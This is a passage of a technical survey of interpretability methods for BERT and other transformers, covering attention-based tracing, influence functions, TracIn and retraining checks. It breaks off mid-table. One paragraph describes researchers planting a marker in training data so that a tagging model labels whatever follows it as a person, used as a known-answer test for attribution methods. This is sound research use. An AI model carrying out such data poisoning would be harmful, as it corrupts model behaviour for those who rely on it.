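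The correlation of .85 and the alignment rates of .34 to .59 are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Pascual and colleagues compare words within one head, where every word passes through the same value matrix. Lu and colleagues compare heads for one pair of positions, where the matrices differ. An attention weight is more useful for ranking words than for ranking heads.

### Left-to-right models

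Researchers have measured similar things in several models that generate text from left to right. *Information Flow Routes* works backwards through Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and judges each contribution $z_j$ to a vector $y$ by how close it comes to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

The importance of $z_j$ is its proximity divided by the sum of all proximities. (The length $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values.) Contributions of 3 and 1 add up to 4, and their importances are 75% and 25%. Contributions of 5 and −1 also add up to 4, but their importances are 100% and 0%. The measure discards anything that opposes the total, which would make it risky for studying attractors.

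In *Information Flow Routes*, heads and feed-forward networks were generally more active in the lower layers than in the upper ones across 1,000 sentences. The most extreme case was the first full stop in a text, whose vector passed along the skip connections almost unchanged through most of the network. It functioned like a marker for the beginning of the text for later tokens, even when it belonged to an abbreviation such as "St.". The paper gives no overall proportion for skip connections to compare with BERT's 18.8% or 75.4%.

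#### The best route against all routes

*RIFT*, from October 2026, tests attention-based tracing against actual changes to the input in four small models (at most 4 billion parameters) from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. It replaces one word of the prompt at a time, measures how much the answer's score changes, and checks which tracing method best predicts the size of those changes.

The method starts from the matrices of attention rollout, which give attention and the skip connection equal weight. It treats the inverse of each weight as a resistance and scores a word by the lowest total resistance, $\sum_\ell 1/w_\ell$, of any route from that word to the answer position. Across nine sets of 64 prompts, the average rank correlation with the measured effects was .52 to .68. This is a good result, because the effects measured with two different random replacements for the same word correlated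 at only .59 to .71. Attention rollout, which adds up all routes, averaged between −.03 and .32, depending on the type of task.

Rollout fails in these models largely because it counts routes. In a left-to-right model, information can only move forwards, so an early word has many more routes to the final position than a late one. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the word just before the final position and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a word 100 positions back. The many weak routes together outweigh the few strong ones. BERT doesn't have this particular problem, because information moves in both directions and every word has the same number of routes to [MASK].

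As with BERT's subject, the best route usually moved only once. But this isn't independent evidence about skip connections, because under the half-and-half rule staying put has a resistance of only 1 to 2 per layer, while a move with an attention weight of 0.1 has a resistance of 20. A two-move detour would have lower resistance than the direct move only if each of its moves were roughly twice as strong.

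The layer where the move happens is more informative, because the rule doesn't determine it. On the artificial tasks, 87% of the routes in the Qwen3 models moved at one layer, the 20th of 28 in the smaller models and the 25th of 36 in the larger one, both about 70% of the way up. In BERT-base, Hao and Linzen found the move at around layer 9 of 12, or 75%. The similarity is suggestive, but *RIFT* didn't test these layers by intervening on them, and the Llama model's routes were less concentrated at one layer.

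#### Switching attention off partway up

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) intervened on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer research model from 2023. They set the output of every attention block to zero from a chosen layer onwards, and in separate runs did the same to the feed-forward networks. They left the skip connections in place throughout.

For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", they recorded where the model's original first choice for the next word ended up in the new ranking:

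| Switched off from layer (counting from 0) | Attention off | Feed-forward networks off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346th | 29,138th |
| 1 | 7th | 29th |
| 4 | 8th | 112th |
| 8 | 9th | 9th |
| 12 | 6th | 2nd |
| 16 | 2nd | 1st |
| 20 | 1st | 2nd |
| 23 | 1st | 1st |

With all attention off, the model has to predict the next word from "when" alone. One layer of attention raised the original choice from 346th to 7th. The original choice returned to first place when attention stayed on until layer 20, but not when it was off from layer 16. Attention in the upper part of the network was therefore still affecting the ranking of the leading candidates.

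Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final word choice depends more directly on the feed-forward networks than on attention. The table supports this for the early layers but not for the middle ones, where switching off attention pushed the original choice further down than switching off the feed-forward networks did. Switching off the feed-forward networks did, however, distort the overall probabilities much more, even at layer 12. The researchers show this comparison for only two prompts, and setting values to zero can damage a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. Still, comparing only attention with skip connections leaves out the feed-forward network, a major part of each layer. Kobayashi and colleagues exclude it, and Lu and colleagues fold it into the edges of their graph.

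### Why a small share can decide the answer

The measurements indicate that, broadly, each position in BERT keeps most of its own vector at each layer and takes in relatively little from other words. The mixing ratio and the influence patterns both support this conclusion, although the first uses the lengths of vectors and the second uses derivatives. Attention rollout, the attention-based pattern and RIFT provide no further evidence, because each assigns half of every step to the skip connection in advance.

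The answer depends on attention. Before the first attention block, the vector at [MASK] is the same whether the subject is "author" or "authors", so everything at [MASK] that distinguishes the two must arrive through attention, however small a part of the vector it is.

A small example makes the difference between length and effect concrete. Suppose the vector at [MASK] has an own part of length 8 and a context part of length 2, so the mixing ratio is 20%:

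| | Score of "is" | Score of "are" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own part, length 8 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Context part, length 2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The own part raises both verbs' scores equally, so it cancels in the difference between them, and the whole preference for "is" comes from the context part. Real vectors won't divide this neatly, but the example shows why the mixing ratio doesn't measure attention's share of the decision. It also weakens the suggestion that heads are easy to remove because attention contributes so little. If other heads can do the same job, removing one will be harmless even when the model can't do without attention as a whole.

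Skip connections are as necessary as attention heads. They preserve the subject's grammatical number until a head uses it, then preserve the result at [MASK]. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell in most tasks when they replaced skip connections with heads. A path that stays at "author" for five layers and moves in the sixth depends on both skip connections and attention, so its influence can't be divided between them.

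For subject-verb agreement, a more useful ratio would count only the part of each vector that encodes grammatical number. Kobayashi and colleagues' method already splits the vector at [MASK] into pieces, and Hao and Linzen have identified the directions that encode singular and plural in BERT-base. Measuring each piece along those directions would show how much of the number information at [MASK] arrives at each layer and how much was already there. If the intervention results are right, the newly arrived share should be largest from about the ninth layer onward.

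## Tracing a prediction to training examples, and checking by retraining

The methods so far all take BERT's parameters as given. Influence functions instead trace a prediction to the training data by estimating how much each training example affected it through those parameters. One can check these estimates by removing examples, retraining the model and comparing the predictions.

### From extra weight to a change in the loss

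Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. Koh and Liang give one example a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. The minimum moves from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta + \Delta$, where the gradient must again be zero:

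$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, so is $\Delta$, and the first term is approximately $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. (There is no constant term because the gradient of $R$ was zero at the old minimum.) In the second term we can ignore $\Delta$, since $\epsilon$ times $\Delta$ is smaller still. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L = 0$, or

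$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the training data constrains them. Suppose a linear model has one weight per word, and 100 training sentences contain "good" but only 2 contain "sublime". The curvature for each weight is proportional to its word's count, so a gradient of the same size moves the weight for "sublime" 50 times as far.

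The last step is the chain rule, which turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function, the change in test loss per unit of extra weight on a training example. A positive value means that the example hurts the prediction. Removing an example takes away its weight of $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon = -1/n$.

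We can work this out by hand for a model that fits a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2 and 6. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, it settles on their mean, 3. The gradient for the 6 is $\theta - x = -3$ and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 6 means $\epsilon = -1/3$, so the predicted change is

$$\Delta \approx -\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \times 1 \times (-3) = -1$$

The formula predicts a new mean of 2.0, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula still divides by three values after removing the 6. This error shrinks quickly with more data. For a mean of $n$ values, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the predicted change, a factor of 1.5 here but only 1.0001 for 10,000 values.

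If the test value is 0, the gradient of its loss at $\theta = 3$ is 3, and the predicted change in that loss is $3 \times (-1) = -3$. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 1.125, a change of −3.375, so the 6 was harmful to this prediction.

### Damping and the estimate of the inverse

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. If the curvature in some direction is −0.01, its inverse is −100, so the formula predicts a large parameter change in the wrong direction. If the curvature is zero, the inverse doesn't exist.

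The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a curvature of −0.01 becomes 0.01. Damping has the same effect as penalizing movement of the parameters away from their current values, so it also shrinks the predicted changes. In the example with three numbers, $\lambda = 1$ would halve the predicted move and give 2.5 instead of 2.0.

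The other difficulty is size. A model with 14.7 million trainable parameters has a Hessian with about $2 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it down by estimating only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the test loss. They start with $r_0 = v$ and repeat

$$r_j = v + (I - H_j)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example or a small batch. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector at about the cost of a gradient, without computing the whole matrix. Once $r$ has settled, scoring each training example takes only its gradient and a dot product.

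The recursion works because $1/h = 1 + (1-h) + (1-h)^2 + \ldots$ for a curvature $h$ between 0 and 1. With $h = 0.5$, the estimate goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, and so on, approaching 2. Curvatures that are too large must first be scaled down. The estimate converges much more slowly in flat directions, where $h$ is small. After 2,500 steps it reaches 92% of the correct value for $h = 0.001$ but only 22% for $h = 0.0001$, so stopping early acts as extra damping.

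Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. These results were encouraging, but BERT has tens of thousands of times as many parameters as that network.

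### Removing a tenth of BERT's training examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov ran a retraining check on BERT-base in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They used 10,000 training examples for each of two tasks. One was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). To save computation, they fine-tuned only the last 4 of BERT's 12 layers and the output layer. Even so, scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

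They defined the loss by the label BERT actually predicted, right or wrong, and reversed the sign so that a positive score means support for that prediction. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training data, retrained, and measured the change in BERT's confidence. They did this with five random seeds:

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
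| Most opposing | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
| Least influential | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Han and colleagues don't define the ± values. If they are standard errors, removing the most supportive examples differs from random removal by 3.5 standard errors in sentiment and 5 in inference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the least influential examples, the differences from random removal are well within noise in both tasks. Removing opposing examples differs from random removal by 2.5 standard errors in sentiment, although the +0.17% itself can't be distinguished from zero, and by only about one in inference. If the ± values are instead standard deviations across the five seeds, the inference difference for opposing examples would be borderline.

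So the scores identify a group of training examples that BERT's predictions depend on. But because the test removes 1,000 examples at once, it doesn't show that the ranking within the group is right or that any single example matters.

Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation, because supportive examples probably tend to have the same label as the prediction. In the one inference case that Han and colleagues print in full, the four most supportive examples all have the label "entailment", and the two most opposing examples have the other label. Removing 1,000 examples with mostly one label would make BERT less confident in that label for any input. Only about a third of the training pairs for inference are entailments, and this could remove nearly a third of those entailments. A better control would remove random examples with the same mix of labels.

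The inverse Hessian may also have contributed little to the scores. Han and colleagues used 2,500 steps, a damping term of 0.003 and a scaling factor of 10,000. If the scaling factor applies to both the Hessian and the damping term, the estimate is far from converged in most directions. If it applies only to the Hessian, the damping is equivalent to 30 on the original scale, which would fit their report that the estimate converged. Either way, the method treats all directions with a curvature below 1 nearly alike, so the scores may be close to a plain comparison of gradients.

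### Influential examples and salient words

Han and colleagues next asked whether influential training examples are consistent with word saliency, which scores each word of the *test* input. To compute these scores, they multiplied each word's vector by the gradient of the loss and reversed the sign, so that a positive score again means support for the prediction.

In sentiment, training examples that contained the most supportive word of the test input also tended to have more influence. In inference the tendency was reversed. They then deleted one word from the test input, recalculated the influence scores, and checked how many of the top 0.1% of training examples (ten examples) stayed the same:

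| Word deleted from the test input | Overlap in sentiment | Overlap in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The researchers expected that deleting the most supportive word would change the list of influential training examples the most, since it could change the prediction. This was true in sentiment analysis, but in natural language inference, deleting the most opposing word changed the list more.

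Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree in sentiment but not in inference, where the answer depends on relations between words. This is plausible but slightly overstates the disagreement. In both tasks, deleting a word with high saliency of either sign changed the list more than deleting a median word, so saliency does identify words that matter for influence. The mismatch in inference is in the sign. We can't tell from this mismatch which method is wrong, because the saliency scores rely on a derivative at a single point, which can mislead where the function is flat.

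The two tasks also used different test inputs, with 50 natural sentences for sentiment and 30 constructed pairs for inference. The pairs came from HANS, a test set for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most supportive training example for this pair had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. In both pairs, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words, though the two pairs have no words in common.

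### A measure of data artifacts

In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment will get many pairs wrong. This shortcut relies on a data artifact, a pattern in the training set that predicts the label but isn't the real reason for it.

Han and colleagues reasoned that if BERT uses word overlap, then the training examples with the most influence, whether supportive or opposing, should have high overlap. They plotted the overlap of each training example against its influence score $s$, in standard deviations from the mean, and fitted a quadratic curve:

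$$\text{overlap} \approx a + b\,s + c\,s^2$$

A positive $c$ means that the curve is U-shaped, with high overlap at both extremes. If $c$ is zero, overlap is no more common at the extremes than a straight line would predict. The average values of $c$ were:

| Test pairs | $c$ for word overlap |
|---|---|
| HANS, BERT predicts entailment | 0.00328 |
| HANS, BERT predicts no entailment | 0.00330 |
| 50 natural pairs | 0.00065 |

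With $c = 0.0033$, a training example five standard deviations from the mean would have about 8 percentage points more overlap than the linear part of the curve predicts. The coefficient was practically the same whether BERT predicted entailment or no entailment on HANS. Han and colleagues take this to mean that BERT still recognizes the artifact when it predicts no entailment, which counting its answers would not show.

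They also added "not" to the hypotheses of HANS pairs that were true entailments. The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while that for negation words rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, so the influential examples changed with the input in the expected direction.

Han and colleagues point out that a high coefficient is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that BERT exploited the artifact. All HANS pairs have complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap may have similar gradients just because they resemble the HANS pairs. The natural next step would be to remove high-overlap entailment pairs from the training data, retrain BERT, and see whether it predicts entailment less often on HANS.

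### Making the search faster

Finding the most influential examples for a single test input took over two hours with the full inference dataset of about 390,000 examples. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to about a minute and a half, using BERT-base with its first nine layers frozen.

Most of the time saved comes from a nearest-neighbour filter. It compares BERT's final vector for the test input with its final vectors for all training examples and keeps the closest 1,000, so influence is calculated only for those. The recursion also uses very small batches, and averaging several independent runs on separate graphics cards offsets the extra noise. The filter alone made the search about 10 times faster. Adding the faster recursion raised the speedup to 38 times, and using four graphics cards raised it to 82 times.

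However, the filter misses many influential examples. Guo and colleagues found close to 60% of the most influential examples among 50,000 neighbours, and about 20% among 5,000. The share can only be lower with the 1,000 neighbours used for the 82-fold speed-up. They report correlations above .99 between the fast and full scores, but these can cover only the examples that pass the filter.

The examples that do pass seem useful. Loss on the test input rose when Guo and colleagues removed up to 100 helpful examples and retrained, and it fell when they removed harmful ones. The fast and full methods gave similar results, and both generally did better than random selection.

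They also used the scores to correct BERT's errors on HANS. They took a few labelled HANS examples, found the training examples most helpful for them, and trained BERT a little further on those. Accuracy rose by more than 5.8 percentage points, about 2.5 points more than when they trained BERT further on the labelled HANS examples themselves. On the HANS pairs that test word overlap in general, the loss improved but the accuracy didn't. In a test on product reviews, further training on the helpful examples made little difference.

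This is evidence that influence scores can select good examples for further training. It's weaker evidence that they identify which training examples a prediction depended on, since training on an example again can help even if removing it at the start would have changed nothing.

### The case that influence functions are fragile

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining in image networks of increasing size and in a tiny network that classifies flowers. The flower network was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. Its scores had a rank correlation of .97 with retraining when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but .51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from .82 to .56.

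The correlations were lower for larger networks. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, they ranged from .09 to .36 on two small datasets when the network was trained with weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they were below .15 for both test images.

These figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. For most networks, Basu and colleagues retrained only for the 40 or 50 examples with the highest scores, which leaves out most of the range of scores and can make a correlation harder to detect. But they chose examples in the same way for a network with only 2,600 parameters, and its correlations on handwritten digits were .82 to .95 with weight decay. The choice of examples therefore probably doesn't fully explain the figures.

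Basu and colleagues point out another problem with the ImageNet result. When they continued training for two epochs (passes through the data) with *no* image removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one of the 1.2 million images presumably changes the loss far less. The experiment therefore compared an uncertain estimate with an even noisier measurement.

### The reply that they answer a different question

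Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Two are genuine errors: treating a curved function as straight, and estimating the inverse Hessian only roughly. The other three arise because the formula and the retraining measure different things:

- Retraining usually starts from scratch and may end at a different minimum, while the formula describes a small move from the current parameters.
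- Damping penalizes any move away from those parameters, and retraining doesn't.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining for longer also includes the effect of finishing the training.

The values 1, 2 and 6 illustrate the last point. Suppose a model is trained to estimate their mean, 3, but training stops at 2.5. Continuing to the end without the 6 gives 1.5, a change of −1. But continuing with all three values would have raised the estimate by 0.5, to 3, so leaving out the 6 made a difference of −1.5.

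Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the damped formula does answer. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ holds the parameters at which training actually stopped. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were, with $D_i$ measuring the difference. The second makes the model worse on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters nearby. In other words, how would this model change if it had to unlearn one example while otherwise staying as it is?

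For the three numbers with $\lambda = 1$, the PBRF is 2.4. The damped formula gave 2.5, so it is close to the PBRF and far from the retrained value of 1.5. Bae and colleagues found the same in networks that recognize handwritten digits. The table gives the correlations between influence scores and each kind of measured change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
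|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | −.55 | .22 | .98 |
| LeNet | −.19 | .32 | .93 |
| AlexNet | −.16 | .51 | .99 |
| VGG13 | .45 | −.28 | .98 |
| ResNet-20 | .09 | .02 | .81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so correlations of up to about .44 in either direction could easily be chance. The correlations in the last column are far larger. They also trained a two-layer transformer on news text, where stopping early contributed most to the gap. This is relevant to BERT because fine-tuning usually stops after a few epochs. Han and colleagues had suggested that stopping early might only add the same constant to every example's score, which would leave the ranking unchanged, but they didn't test this separately.

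The reply convincingly explains why the two measurements disagree. It only partly justifies the method, because the PBRF was constructed to match the formula, including its damping. Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but the user still has to decide whether the PBRF measures what they need. It may well do so for finding mislabelled examples. It does not establish whether BERT would have made the same prediction without a certain document.

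This reading is now common. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF for much larger models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as exact for the PBRF rather than as an approximation to retraining. The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of fully removing an example is still an approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

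### Which training run to compare with

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so retraining without a given example can lead to different predictions from run to run. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) therefore re-examined both the influence scores and the metrics and procedures researchers use to validate them.

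One solution is to average over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check for GPT-2 small with 1,024 training passages. For each of 50 random seeds, it trains one model on all the passages and 50 more with one passage missing from each, for a total of 2,550 models. Models with the same seed start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order, which cancels much of the noise. This is feasible only because the training set is tiny.

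The alternative is to study one particular training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the output depends only on the weights of the examples, and then checks predictions by resuming training from a saved state. The accuracy of the predictions still depends on the training recipe, because the method requires the output to vary smoothly with those weights.

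The classical formula also doesn't account for the order of examples within a single training run. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out that it always gives two identical examples the same score, even if one was used at the start of training and the other at the end. In a 410-million-parameter language model, they estimated that examples had a large influence very early in training, little for a long time afterwards, and more again towards the end. Order probably matters less in Han and colleagues' experiments than in a model trained on each document once, because they fine-tuned BERT on every example three times.

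### Tests with a known answer

Because of these difficulties, some researchers check whether influence scores can find examples that *should* matter. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, planted a marker next to names in the training data of a transformer that labels people, places and organizations. The model learned to label whatever followed the marker as a person. Their version of influence functions scores single words instead of whole sentences, and for every affected test word, the training word it ranked as most influential was next to a marker. Scores for whole sentences ranked a sentence with the marker first only 26.3% of the time. But searching for training words with similar vectors also found the planted examples, so the test doesn't show that influence functions add anything beyond a similarity search.

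In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) tested influence scores by retraining. They trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset, added up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and checked how well the totals predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. The rank correlation was .43 to .50 on four image tasks. By this measure, the scores partly predict the effects of training data but are far from an accurate substitute for retraining.

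Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test for grammar in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without any sentences their filter flagged as containing a certain construction. One construction was the reflexive pronoun, as in "the boy hurt himself", which Lu and colleagues also used. They kept only test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so there was good reason to think the removed sentences had taught the full model the construction.

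For each test sentence, training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, just as the score of "are" is subtracted from the score of "is". In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right construction for test sentences like "there are few cars". The figure was at most 30% for reflexives and at most 35% for facts about the world.

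BM25, a search formula that only compares words, scored 100% on reflexives. This is limited evidence against the influence scores, because the two versions of a test sentence differ in a word like "himself", and BM25 can find the right sentences by searching for that word. Many of the other sentences that the influence scores selected were also related to the task. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but does link a pronoun to an earlier noun of the same gender. A model could learn part of the rule from such sentences, so a low score for the influence method may mean that the filter was too narrow. Testing this would require removing those sentences too and retraining.

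Sindlinger and colleagues also compared three ways of handling the Hessian. K-FAC, which approximates it layer by layer using products of smaller matrices, did best on all four grammatical constructions. A simpler correction called TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients with no correction was consistently the weakest, which suggests that Han and colleagues' heavily damped scores for BERT could be improved. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so we don't know how much these rankings would vary from run to run.

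## Which layers carry the influence of training data

The simplest way to compare a training example with a test example is to multiply their gradients and leave out the Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues built a method called TracIn on this idea in 2020. Suppose that one training step uses only the example $z$. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z, \theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the loss on a test example changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta)$. TracIn adds up the predicted reductions over several saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

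$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla L(z, \theta_c)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_c)$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ should lower the test loss, so the sign is the reverse of the influence function's.

Every parameter belongs to one layer, so the dot product splits exactly into one term per layer:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L(z, \theta_c)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_c)$$

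Take a model with two layers, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1. If the training gradient is (2, 1) in the first layer and (1, −1) in the second, and the test gradient is (3, 0) and (0, 2), the layers contribute 0.6 and −0.2. The total is 0.4, so the example is helpful, but the second layer alone would make it look harmful. (An influence function doesn't split this neatly, because the inverse Hessian mixes the layers.)

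Researchers often leave layers out of influence calculations to save computation. Han and colleagues lost nothing by leaving out BERT's first eight layers, because they had frozen those layers and frozen parameters can't carry any influence. Training the whole model and then scoring examples by the last layer only is riskier. This was common practice until *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argued that the last layer is a particularly bad choice.

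### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues start their argument with a small linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which every training example has a feature of its own. The model can fit each label $y_i$ by setting $w_i = y_i$ and leaving the bias $b$ at 0. Suppose that $b$ starts at 0 and stays there because the examples that push it up balance those that push it down. Each example still has a non-zero gradient for $b$, so the bias adds something to every influence score, although deleting it wouldn't change the model.

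They call this the cancellation effect, and they measure it by comparing how hard the examples push on a set of parameters $W$ with how far $W$ actually moves:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_i \eta_c \left\lVert \nabla_W L(z_i, \theta_c) \right\rVert}{\sum_c \left\lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \right\rVert}$$

The example is less convincing than it looks because the balance depends on which examples are present. With two training examples labelled 1 and −1, the bias stays at 0 and the model predicts −1 for the second. If we remove the second example and retrain from zero with a squared loss, $w_1$ and $b$ each rise to 0.5, and the prediction for the removed example becomes 0.5. A third of that change of 1.5 comes through the bias, so a parameter that never moved in the original training can still carry influence when an example is removed.

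The better evidence is experimental. Yeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort news articles from the AGNews dataset into four topics. Its 102 biases had a slightly larger total gradient than its 21,120 weights (not counting the word embeddings) but moved only about a sixth as far. They then removed the most helpful or most harmful training examples for a test article, retrained, and recorded the change in the model's score for the correct topic. A good method should give a large negative number for helpful examples and a large positive one for harmful examples:

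| Layer used for TracIn | Cancellation | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 1,863 | −.077 | .045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −.075 | .022 |
| Third | 3,126 | .012 | .006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −.016 | −.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −.065 | .046 |

The two later layers clearly do worse, but the embeddings do about as well as all layers together. Four layers are too few to tell whether the cause is cancellation or depth.

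The appendix suggests, more specifically, that the last layer fails because its scores mainly show which training examples the model predicts poorly. A last-layer score multiplies the similarity of the training and test examples' final vectors by a term for the model's errors. In a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the error term dominated. Of the 100 top-scoring training comments for a test comment, 49 also ranked at the top by the model's error on them, but only 22 did by similarity. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments.

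### Scores from shared words

Yeh and colleagues therefore went to the other end of the model. Their method, TracIn-WE, uses only the word embeddings, the table in which BERT looks up a vector for each token. BERT-base has 23 million parameters there, but a sentence has non-zero gradients only for the tokens it contains. The dot product thus reduces to a sum over the tokens that two sentences share:

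$$\text{TracIn-WE}(x, x') = \sum_{w \,\in\, x \cap x'} \nabla_{w} L(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_{w} L(x')$$

Here $\nabla_w L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ with respect to the embedding of $w$, and the formula omits the sum over checkpoints. A faster version keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each sentence.

Each term is the share of one word. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "lazy" and "end". For a toxic test comment that used "lazy" as an insult, the word supplied −7.6 of a total score of −9.2. For another, which mentioned "lazy days of summer" but used "end" in a hostile way, "lazy" supplied only −0.25 and "end" −3.12 of −3.45. (Yeh and colleagues print their formulas with an extra minus sign that these examples don't follow.)

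A score based on shared words can still reflect meaning. The embedding of "not" is the same in every sentence, but its gradient varies because backpropagation reaches the embedding through all the layers above it. Yeh and colleagues constructed sentence pairs for natural language inference and compared the gradients of "not" in a trained model. The product of the two gradients was 0.34 for "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", two ordinary negations with the same label. It was −0.12 when the second sentence had a different label, and −0.05 when "not" was part of "not only". These are four invented examples, but they illustrate the mechanism.

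TracIn-WE is connected to influence patterns because the gradient at a word's embedding is the sum of contributions from all paths from that word to the loss. Multiplying two such gradients gives one term for each pair of paths, one from the training sentence and one from the test sentence. We could therefore restrict both sums to paths through a given attention head and see how much of the score remains. This would still describe only what the model learns by changing its embeddings, because TracIn-WE leaves out changes to the head's own parameters during training.

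### Removing examples and retraining

The main tests used BERT. For toxic comments and AGNews, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a tiny version, with 2 layers and vectors of 128 numbers, on 50,000 examples. For natural language inference they used the MNLI dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs and BERT-base. They removed between 10 and 100 training examples at a time (20 to 5,000 for MNLI), retrained ten times for each setting, and averaged the change in the score for the correct class. The first number in each cell is for removing helpful examples and the second for removing harmful ones:

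| Task and model | Influence function, last layer | TracIn, last layer | TracIn-WE | TracIn-WE, top ten | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, tiny BERT | −.008 / .014 | −.013 / .023 | −.100 / .149 | −.099 / .151 | −.067 / .063 |
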